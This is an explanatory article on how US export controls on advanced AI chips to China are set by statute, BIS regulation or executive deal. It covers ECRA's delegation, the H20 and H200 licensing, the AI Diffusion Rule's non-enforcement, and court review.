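# Legislation versus executive agreements in setting advanced AI chip export controls

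## AI chip export controls and three ways of setting them

The United States limits the export of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), above all to China. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad. For chips, it usually requires the seller to get a government license before shipping. Congress can set a control by passing a statute. The executive branch can set one by regulation, under power Congress has given it. The president can also bargain over a control with a company or a foreign government, offering to relax it in exchange for something.

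The choice among these routes became a public dispute in September 2026, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On September 23, the day before Xi met President Donald Trump, Senate Democrats held a news conference about chips. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that AI export policy should be set by legislation, not by talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. She singled out Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, saying he "should be nowhere near the negotiating table", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, answered that the administration "has implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", and that Democrats had stood idle while President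 Biden let critical technologies flow overseas.

Warren and Desai were partly addressing different questions: she objected to who decides, and he replied about how strict the current rules are. Both could be right, since a president can keep strict controls while remaining free to trade parts of them away. Congress could also write weak rules if it set them itself. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said at the same event that Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software out of China. He was right at least about chips, because Congress has already given the president the power to do so.

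Legislation would not prevent chip executives from influencing export controls either. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met Republican senators in December 2025. That same year, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, from the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

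### Chips, licenses and the agency that grants them

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. AI developers need thousands of them to train and run models. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes two stated US aims since 2018. They are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the AI that depends on them, and to slow China's effort to build its own chip industry. Much of the worry comes from China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state puts commercial technology to military use. Because of this policy, a Chinese internet company's promise to use chips only for civilian purposes gives little assurance that the army won't end up using them.

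Some people in industry and policy reject this reasoning, arguing that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers and that controls push China to make its own chips. Supporters of controls reply that the Chinese government pursues self-reliance regardless of US policy, and that American chips would supply what Chinese firms cannot yet make.

Three Nvidia products come up throughout this history. Nvidia weakened the H20 to fit under U.S. limits so it could keep selling in China. The H200, a top chip from the generation before Blackwell, is far more powerful than the H20. Blackwell includes the B200. The government compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly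 148 × 16, or 2,370. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 and the B200's is about 36,000. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance for their area. The H20 fell below both.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers these controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which items need a license, and for which destinations, users and uses. Exporters who need a license apply to BIS, which chairs a review with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS can approve the application, deny it or return it without action. Most trade does not require a license. U.S. exports to China totaled $124.6 billion in 2020, and about 18% of that involved items on the control list. BIS required licenses for only 2.1% of the listed items, worth $478 million, according to the Congressional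 Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

A license requirement's effect depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a presumption of denial, few exporters will bother to apply, while under a presumption of approval, the requirement is closer to a formality. BIS can also decide case by case. The executive can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled items, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement remained, but in August BIS approved the sales on terms that gave the U.S. government 15% of the proceeds.

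A license to export chips does not oblige anyone to buy them. Trump cleared H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Nvidia had sold none there by the time he flew to Beijing in May, Semafor reported. The government granted licenses in May. H200 sales in China still brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call.

### Statute, regulation and deal

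A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It binds the executive until Congress changes it or it expires. A chip statute would normally work through BIS. For example, the stated purpose of the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as introduced in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is to make the head of BIS require a license for exports of certain chips. BIS would still handle the applications, but it could no longer decide whether to require a license for those chips.

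A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under power delegated by Congress, and it binds exporters just as a statute does. For chips, the main delegation is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the president standing authority over goods with both civilian and military uses. A regulation is easier to undo than a statute. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In May, under Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

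In a deal, the president or an official acting for him offers a concession on export controls in return for something. The other party may be a company, as in the 15% arrangement for the H20 chip, or a government. In July 2025, for example, BIS lifted license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former U.S. officials objected to such deals, pointing out that earlier administrations had refused when China tried to negotiate over security controls in this way.

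Deals with foreign governments can take four legal forms, which differ in who has to consent and in whether anyone is bound:

- A treaty, in the sense of the U.S. Constitution, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.
- An executive agreement backed by Congress is binding too, but rests on a statute that authorizes it beforehand or approves it afterwards, by ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress approved the current trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in this way.
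- An executive agreement on the president's sole authority binds the country without any vote. Franklin Roosevelt used one in 1933 to settle claims with the Soviet Union when he recognized its government. For trade the ground is narrow, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations.
- A non-binding arrangement creates no legal duty. Governments often label it a memorandum or a framework, and either side can walk away without breaking the law, though perhaps at some political cost.

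Export controls already rest partly on a non-binding understanding, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its roughly forty member countries agree on a common list of military and dual-use goods, and each government decides for itself what to license. BIS takes the items it controls for national security reasons from that list, but American exporters must comply with the EAR rather than with Wassenaar itself.

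### How a deal takes effect

A bargain between two leaders does not by itself change export controls either. A company that needed a license to ship a chip before a summit still needs one afterward. Its position changes when the executive amends the rule or grants the license, and the executive can do either only under power that Congress has delegated. A treaty could be an exception if the negotiators wrote its terms to operate directly as domestic law and the Senate consented, but no president has put a chip deal in that form.

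The trade truce between the United States and China shows how export controls can change alongside an executive agreement. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. In November, with the truce in place, BIS suspended the rule for one year. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that week that the two sides would extend the truce by two months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

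Bessent's announcement did not extend the suspension, which was still due to end on November 9. On November 5, BIS filed a new rule that moved the end date to January 10, 2027. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the agency cited ECRA as its authority for the change and did not mention the truce. The trade publication DIGITIMES linked the extension to the truce in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). If BIS had not filed the rule, the suspension would have lapsed and the Affiliates Rule would have applied to exporters despite the truce.

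If deals depend on delegated power, then choosing between the three routes is largely a choice about how much power Congress should delegate. If Congress lets the president decide which chips need a license and who gets one, he can tighten controls by rule, relax them by license, and offer Beijing either as part of a bargain. If Congress instead bans sales of a given class of chip by statute, with no waiver, BIS cannot lawfully license those sales, and the president can offer only a promise to go back to Congress. Banks's bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions" on the most advanced chips, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On that account, the bill would mainly change who could lift the restriction later, with little effect on what Nvidia may ship today.

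Speed matters as well as the breadth of the delegation. After BIS set its first thresholds in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell below them, and BIS took a year to close the gap. Congress might well have taken longer. A fixed statutory control also would not prevent the executive from holding back new restrictions as part of a bargain. The Congressional Research Service noted that BIS reportedly did this during the 2025 tariff talks. To prevent it, Congress would have to order new controls as well as freeze the existing ones.

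Agencies other than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also direct how the delegated power is used. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access, meaning the rental of computing power from chips in a data center elsewhere. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who negotiates with China, heads Treasury, so the same officials can conduct those negotiations and write chip rules.

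### Main turns, October 2022 to December 2026

Every change in the table that has taken effect came from the executive. Congress appears three times, once for a measure it dropped and twice for bills it had not yet enacted. As of December 9, 2026, The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defense bill within days. The bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as well as the Chip Security Act on tracking chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

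| Date | Event | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Regulation | Congressional Research Service |
| Early 2023 | Washington negotiates equipment controls with Japan and the Netherlands | Deal with governments | Congressional Research Service |
| Oct 2023 | BIS tightens thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia designed for China | Regulation | Congressional Research Service |
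| Dec 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Regulation | Congressional Research Service |
| Jan 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | Morrison Foerster |
| Apr 2025 | Government requires a license for H20 sales to China | Regulation, by notice to one company | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Regulation | Morrison Foerster |
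| July 2025 | BIS lifts chip-software requirements after a rare-earth concession | Deal with China, through licensing | Congressional Research Service |
| Aug 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales for 15% of proceeds | Deal with companies, through licensing | Congressional Research Service |
| Nov 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Deal with China, through a rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
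| Dec 2025 | Congress passes the defense bill without the GAIN AI Act | Statute, dropped | The Business Times |
| Jan 2026 | Trump clears H200 sales to China | Regulation | Semafor |
| May 2026 | Government grants H200 licenses | Regulation, through licensing | Roll Call |
| July 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act enters the Senate defense bill | Statute, pending | Office of Senator Jim Banks |
| Sept 2026 | Washington and Beijing extend the truce by two months | Deal with China | ChinaTechNews.com |
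| Nov 9, 2026 | BIS extends the Affiliates Rule suspension to January 10, 2027 | Deal with China, through a rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Nov 19, 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and removes most of the Diffusion Rule | Regulation | Morrison Foerster |
| Dec 2026 | House puts three chip bills in its final defense bill | Statute, pending on December 9 | The Business Times |

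## The power Congress has given the president

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so BIS can require a license to export a chip only under authority Congress has delegated. The president commands the armed forces, negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, but no clause lets him decide on his own what private companies may sell abroad.

### From expiring laws to a permanent one

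Before the Second World War, the United States rarely restricted exports except during armed conflicts. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress authorized the president to control exports of military equipment and munitions. Congress added civilian goods in 1942 and extended the power into peacetime with the Export Control Act of 1949. It set that Act to expire after two years but kept renewing it for almost twenty years.

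An expiration date gives Congress some leverage, because a president who wants to keep the power has to ask Congress to renew it. That works only if no other law gives him the same power. When an earlier export control law lapsed in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in place under the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act. The next year Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which later presidents used instead.

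To use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and must declare a national emergency, as Chief Justice John Roberts explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs. The president may then regulate or prohibit imports and exports of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. If he wants the emergency to continue, Congress can end it only by passing a law over his veto.

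Today's EAR derive from the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress let lapse repeatedly in the 1980s and 1990s. One camp wanted looser controls to promote exports, while the other worried about national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*. Several attempts to renew the law failed because Congress could not reconcile the two camps, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains. Each time the law lapsed, the president declared an emergency and continued the regulations under IEEPA. The controls rested on IEEPA from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months ending in August 2001, when the 1979 Act was revived by a law that Congress passed to raise penalties for violations.

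A standing emergency is an odd basis for routine licensing. Congress also lost the leverage that expiration dates had given it, because the controls could continue under the emergency even if the law lapsed.

Congress replaced this arrangement in August 2018 with ECRA, passed as part of that year's defense authorization bill. ECRA has no expiration date, but it otherwise changed little at first. It codified long-standing BIS policies and required no changes to the EAR, according to the law firm Akin Gump's client note *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). In a case brought by FedEx, the D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that the Act "legislatively confirmed" an authority the Commerce Department had long exercised.

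ECRA made the president's authority to control exports permanent, so he no longer has to declare an emergency or ask for a renewal. To narrow the law, Congress needs a bill that he will sign or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In the Supreme Court's tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress often finds it nearly impossible to retrieve powers it has given away.

### What the 2018 Act authorizes

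The Act's main provisions begin at section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which sets out the policy behind it. The United States is to use export controls only after considering the effect on its own economy, and only to the extent necessary to further its foreign policy or to keep an item from adding significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms U.S. security. Congress opened its export control policy in the 1979 Act with much the same wording.

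Section 4811 also lists more specific purposes, including preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights, and carrying out commitments under international agreements and arrangements. Congress also declared that national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. It said this leadership depends on U.S. firms being competitive in world markets, and that officials must try not to damage that leadership.

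Opponents of selling Nvidia's H200 to China can cite the Act's concern with military potential, and supporters can cite its concern with competitiveness. Under paragraph 11, the president may use the Act's authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Few measures would pass this test if it were taken literally, because few advance both military superiority and export sales, but in practice the president decides how to weigh the objectives.

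Under section 4812, the central grant of power, the president "shall control" exports of items under U.S. jurisdiction, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. He also controls what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with certain dangers, such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign intelligence services. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but Congress let him choose which items to control.

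Most of the practical tools are in section 4813 of the U.S. Code. The secretary of commerce, acting for the president, keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States. A control can apply to a product, a buyer or a purpose. Fergusson and colleagues point out that an exporter may need a license even for an unlisted item if a foreign army will use it.

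The secretary can also attach conditions to a license, revoke it, or create exceptions to the licensing requirement. He can impose a requirement on a single company by sending it a notice, which is how the government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Section 4813(a)(16) also lets him take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, provided no other law prohibits it. This catch-all has proved important in court.

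Under sections 4814 and 4815, the president must rely on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the director of national intelligence for advice and for approval of the criteria behind the lists. Appropriate agencies must also take part in licensing decisions, but neither section gives the Pentagon a veto over a chip license. The detailed procedure comes from a 1995 executive order. Congress only recommended that administrations follow it, and a president can amend it.

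Congress was more demanding about new technology. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the president must run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not on existing lists of critical technologies. The process must include a public comment period. Once officials have identified a technology, Commerce must at least require a license to send it to any country under a U.S. arms embargo, including China.

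This section of the law would do little to make chip controls mandatory. Commerce does not have to require a license when an American company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers, which seems to describe an ordinary sale of Nvidia chips. Even where a license is mandatory, Commerce may grant it. The department was also slow to use the section. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, criticized it for asking the public in 2019 and 2020 how to define these technologies and then failing to act, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

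### What the Act leaves open

ECRA sets no threshold for chips. The performance limits are all in the EAR, and BIS can change them by rule.

Congress does not vote before BIS imposes or lifts a control. Section 4821(c) of the U.S. Code requires the president to tell the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance about proposed amendments to the EAR and explain their purpose. The committees can object, but the Act gives them no way to stop an amendment. The requirement covers only amendments, so BIS can start approving licenses under an unchanged rule without telling the committees first. Congress must receive 30 days' notice before Commerce licenses certain exports to countries listed as supporting terrorism, but China is not on that list.

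Whether the president may loosen a control for reasons of trade is a closer question. No provision expressly forbids it, but a critic could cite paragraph 11 to argue that selling more soybeans is not among the objectives in section 4811. The Act also requires Commerce to deny a license that would significantly harm the U.S. defense industrial base. Section 4815 defines that harm narrowly, to cover, for example, a reduced supply of an American-made item that the Pentagon is likely to buy, or the loss of skilled workers needed to make one. The critic would have to show that a sale weakened American defense production, and evidence that it strengthened the Chinese army would not meet the definition.

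The president's lawyers could point out that the Act's purposes include foreign policy and keeping commitments under international arrangements. They could even defend the 2025 exchange of chip-design software for rare-earth magnets as helping American manufacturers. The president seems to have the stronger argument, at least where he can connect the concession to security or foreign policy.

Congress can write more specific controls into the same framework. In April 2024 it passed the No Technology for Terror Act, which requires a license before certain foreign-made products of American technology can go to Iran. The Act still lets the secretary of commerce waive the requirement by finding that a waiver is in the national interest and reporting the reasons to four committees. The Act's authority ends after seven years.

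### What courts can review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or unlawful. Section 4821(a) exempts almost everything the government does under ECRA's export control provisions from both the comment process and this court review. The exemption goes back to the 1979 Act, in section 2412 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*. According to the National Academies, that Act was the only major export control statute exempt from APA review.

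Under section 4819 of the U.S. Code (2021), BIS must offer a company a hearing on the record before it can fine the company or bar it from exporting as a civil penalty. A company accused of breaking a chip control therefore has procedural rights that it lacked when BIS wrote the control.

A company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal power. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to win that argument. In 2020 the Commerce Department added Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, to the Entity List for allegedly using forced labor. The list cuts foreign companies off from most American exports. The company denied the allegation and sued.

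To win, it had to show that Congress had barred ordinary review only by implication and that no other procedure was available. It also had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough. The court repeated an earlier comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

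Changji Esquel had a serious textual argument, because the provision on listing foreign companies, section 4813(a)(2), refers to threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programs. Congress mentioned human rights elsewhere, in section 4811(2)(D). The judges answered that the catch-all in section 4813(a)(16) was broad enough to cover the listing and that nothing in the Act prohibited it. They also deferred to the executive on foreign affairs and national security. The ruling, early in the case, held only that the company was unlikely to succeed. FedEx had lost under the same test eleven days earlier.

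Constitutional claims also remain possible, because section 4821 sets aside only the APA. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. Changji Esquel alleged a violation of due process, but the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide that claim. Free speech arguments have had some success against controls on software, but they would be of little use to a company that wants to ship chips. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to encryption controls, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

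A newer argument concerns *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warns that BIS is vulnerable because it relies on broad terms such as "national security" and has stretched them without clear justification. But *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, from which ECRA is exempt. The D.C. Circuit's test already favored the government more than the old rule of deference did, so a challenger would have to persuade judges to reconsider the test.

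Someone who sued to stop a loosening of the controls would face further obstacles. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, and a citizen's belief that a chip sale endangers the country is not one. ECRA also contains no "clear and mandatory" prohibition on selling any particular chip to China. A statutory ban would provide one, but the plaintiff would still have to show an injury.

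### The president's position after a ban

The usual guide to conflicts between a president and a statute comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it. Justice Robert Jackson, in a concurring opinion that later courts have followed, described three situations:

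- **Congress has authorized the act.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** The president must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where his authority and that of Congress may overlap.
- **Congress has forbidden it, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

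If a president promised Xi Jinping that a Chinese company could buy Blackwell chips, BIS could license the sale under ECRA. The president would be acting with the authority of Congress, even if most members opposed that sale. If Congress had banned such sales and provided no waiver, the president would need a constitutional power of his own that Congress cannot limit, and it is hard to see what that would be. He can negotiate with Xi about chips, but selling them is foreign commerce. In his opinion in the Supreme Court's tariff case, Gorsuch quoted the legal scholar H. Jefferson Powell as saying that the president has no independent power to regulate that commerce directly.

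Putting the promise into an executive agreement probably would not rescue it. The president's best precedent would be *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court upheld Ronald Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, although IEEPA did not authorize it. The suspension was part of the settlement that freed the American hostages. But Congress had not forbidden that settlement, and the justices repeatedly stressed that their decision was narrow.

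A ban's effect therefore depends heavily on its details. If Congress lets the president waive the ban by finding that a sale is in the national interest, a president who makes that finding is again acting with authority from Congress.

### The tariff decision and export controls

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. At one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued. They won in the lower courts, which paused their rulings so the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

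The six justices agreed that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax, because Congress treats the two as separate powers. The government could not name another statute in which "regulate" included the power to tax, and no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the question.

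One could reasonably argue that this reasoning applies to ECRA. Earlier major questions cases dealt with vaccines, power plants and student loans, so the doctrine is not limited to taxes. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergencies, or for foreign affairs where tariffs were concerned. Gorsuch rejected the view, which he attributed to Justice Clarence Thomas, that Congress may give away all of its power over foreign trade.

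BIS has also used its authority ambitiously, as in the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule on remote access. Congress gave the president control over exports and transfers of "items". A challenger could argue that a customer who rents time on a chip receives no item, and that BIS needs clearer permission from Congress to regulate something so important.

The argument on the other side is stronger for ordinary chip controls. Congress expressly told the president to control exports, so nobody has to infer that power from a vague phrase. Even IEEPA expressly covers prohibiting exports, and the tariff ruling did not change that. A license requirement does not raise revenue, whereas tariffs fall under the taxing power, which the government conceded only Congress holds in peacetime. Presidents had been restricting exports for decades when Congress passed ECRA, but no president before Trump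 had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. Gorsuch allowed that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress have overlapping powers, and controls on military technology are closer than tariffs to the president's role as commander in chief.

The government could also cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Court upheld a law that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, then at war with each other. Gorsuch read the case narrowly. The law covered one class of goods and two countries, and it required the president to find first that a ban might help restore peace. ECRA is far broader, so *Curtiss-Wright* supports a targeted chip ban better than a worldwide licensing scheme.

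The difference in procedure may matter more than any of these points. The tariff plaintiffs had ordinary judicial review, and under Roberts's approach the government had to show that Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs. A company challenging a chip rule has to show that Congress clearly prohibited the rule, so the government wins if the statute is unclear.

The decision is more of a threat to arrangements in which the government takes a share of chip sales, since six justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. It offers little to critics who think BIS approves too many sales, because the major questions doctrine limits the powers the executive can claim without clear permission from Congress, and ECRA expressly gives BIS the power to grant licenses.

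## How the executive branch makes, changes and drops a chip rule

Congress exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure, so BIS largely decides how to make a chip rule. It can spend months writing a detailed regulation or stop one company's sales with a phone call and a letter. It can also leave a regulation in place but announce that it will not enforce it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

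### The ordinary route

BIS staff usually write the first draft, including the technical definitions, and show it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Important rules then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that collects other agencies' objections and can hold a rule back. The drafts stay confidential, but the office publishes a list of the rules it receives. On February 26, 2026, it announced that BIS had sent it a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had said in 2025 that this project would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined system, so exporters could see that a replacement was coming without knowing what it would require.

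BIS then publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. For chips it has usually chosen an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It used that form for its first major chip controls in October 2022 and again a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023). Agencies often reserve the form for emergencies (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), but BIS doesn't have to show that there is one because it can cite ECRA.

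BIS has a good reason to skip advance comment when it tightens a control, because Chinese buyers could learn from a published proposal what to stockpile and roughly how long they had. That reason doesn't apply when BIS loosens a control, but the agency still went straight to a final rule in January 2026 when it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

The public comments on an interim final rule after BIS issues it, and BIS is free to ignore the comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, filed its comments on the Diffusion Rule on April 15, 2025. BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before the comment period was due to close on May 15.

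Once a rule is in force, agencies make much of the policy through license decisions. Under the 1995 executive order that governs these decisions, an agency that disagrees with BIS about an application can appeal to a committee of senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. BIS can also change the standard for reviewing applications, as it did in January 2026 when it moved Nvidia's H200 and some other chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, BIS required a chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fell within those limits, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeded both.

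BIS can revise a rule quickly when it wants to. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. It published a correction less than a month later, on February 14, titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It suspended the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 after about six weeks (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

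### Faster tools

BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company through a notice that lawyers call an "is informed" letter, after the wording in the EAR. It can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. In August 2022 the government used such a notice to stop Nvidia from shipping its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license, about six weeks before BIS published general rules. Competitors and the public might learn of a letter only if the company discloses it to investors.

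The Entity List targets specific buyers. A committee drawn from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a foreign company by majority vote, and BIS normally publishes the addition with immediate effect. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep it on the list even if the others want it removed. The list is less useful against a buyer that can set up a new company under a different name, which was one reason for the Affiliates Rule.

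BIS also issues guidance on how it interprets its own regulations. Guidance cannot lawfully create a new license requirement, but an exporter who ignores it risks a penalty, because BIS also enforces the regulations. BIS can also announce that it will not enforce a requirement that is still legally in effect. Together, guidance and a non-enforcement announcement caused much confusion over the Diffusion Rule.

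### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register five days before President Biden left office. Earlier chip controls focused on China and countries from which chips might reach it. This rule required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions for close allies and smaller purchases. It capped the number of chips most other countries could import. It also placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it.

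The rule took effect in January, but exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The delay gave the incoming administration time to drop the rule before most of its requirements applied. Two days before the May deadline, the Commerce Department announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

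Commerce released two versions of the announcement, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noticed the difference when it looked into the matter at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) states that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement. GAO knew of no steps Commerce had taken to complete the rescission, though BIS had by then sent its draft to the White House.

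Warren asked whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then cancel it by joint resolution of disapproval. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its enforcement staff. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was unfinished, but found that the order to ignore the Diffusion Rule was complete, applied to everyone and changed companies' rights and obligations, so Commerce should have submitted it. In support, GAO cited Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

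GAO seems right about this. It makes little difference to a company that no longer has to apply for a license whether the agency repealed the requirement or told its inspectors to disregard it. But the opinion did not change what BIS did, because GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule. Some quick actions also fall outside the Act, which exempts rules addressed to a named company and so seems to exempt the letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales.

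### What exporters could rely on

From May 2025 to November 2026, the regulations contained requirements that BIS had announced it would not enforce. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make compliance decisions based on how much risk they would accept. An exporter who relied on the announcement and shipped without a license would have had a strong defense, because punishing that exporter would be unfair. But the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and a press release offers less protection than a license if the next administration takes a different view.

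The worst confusion concerned Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company was located. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company, for example, was covered. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS told its staff to ignore the Diffusion Rule, the older requirement for those chips was part of that rule.

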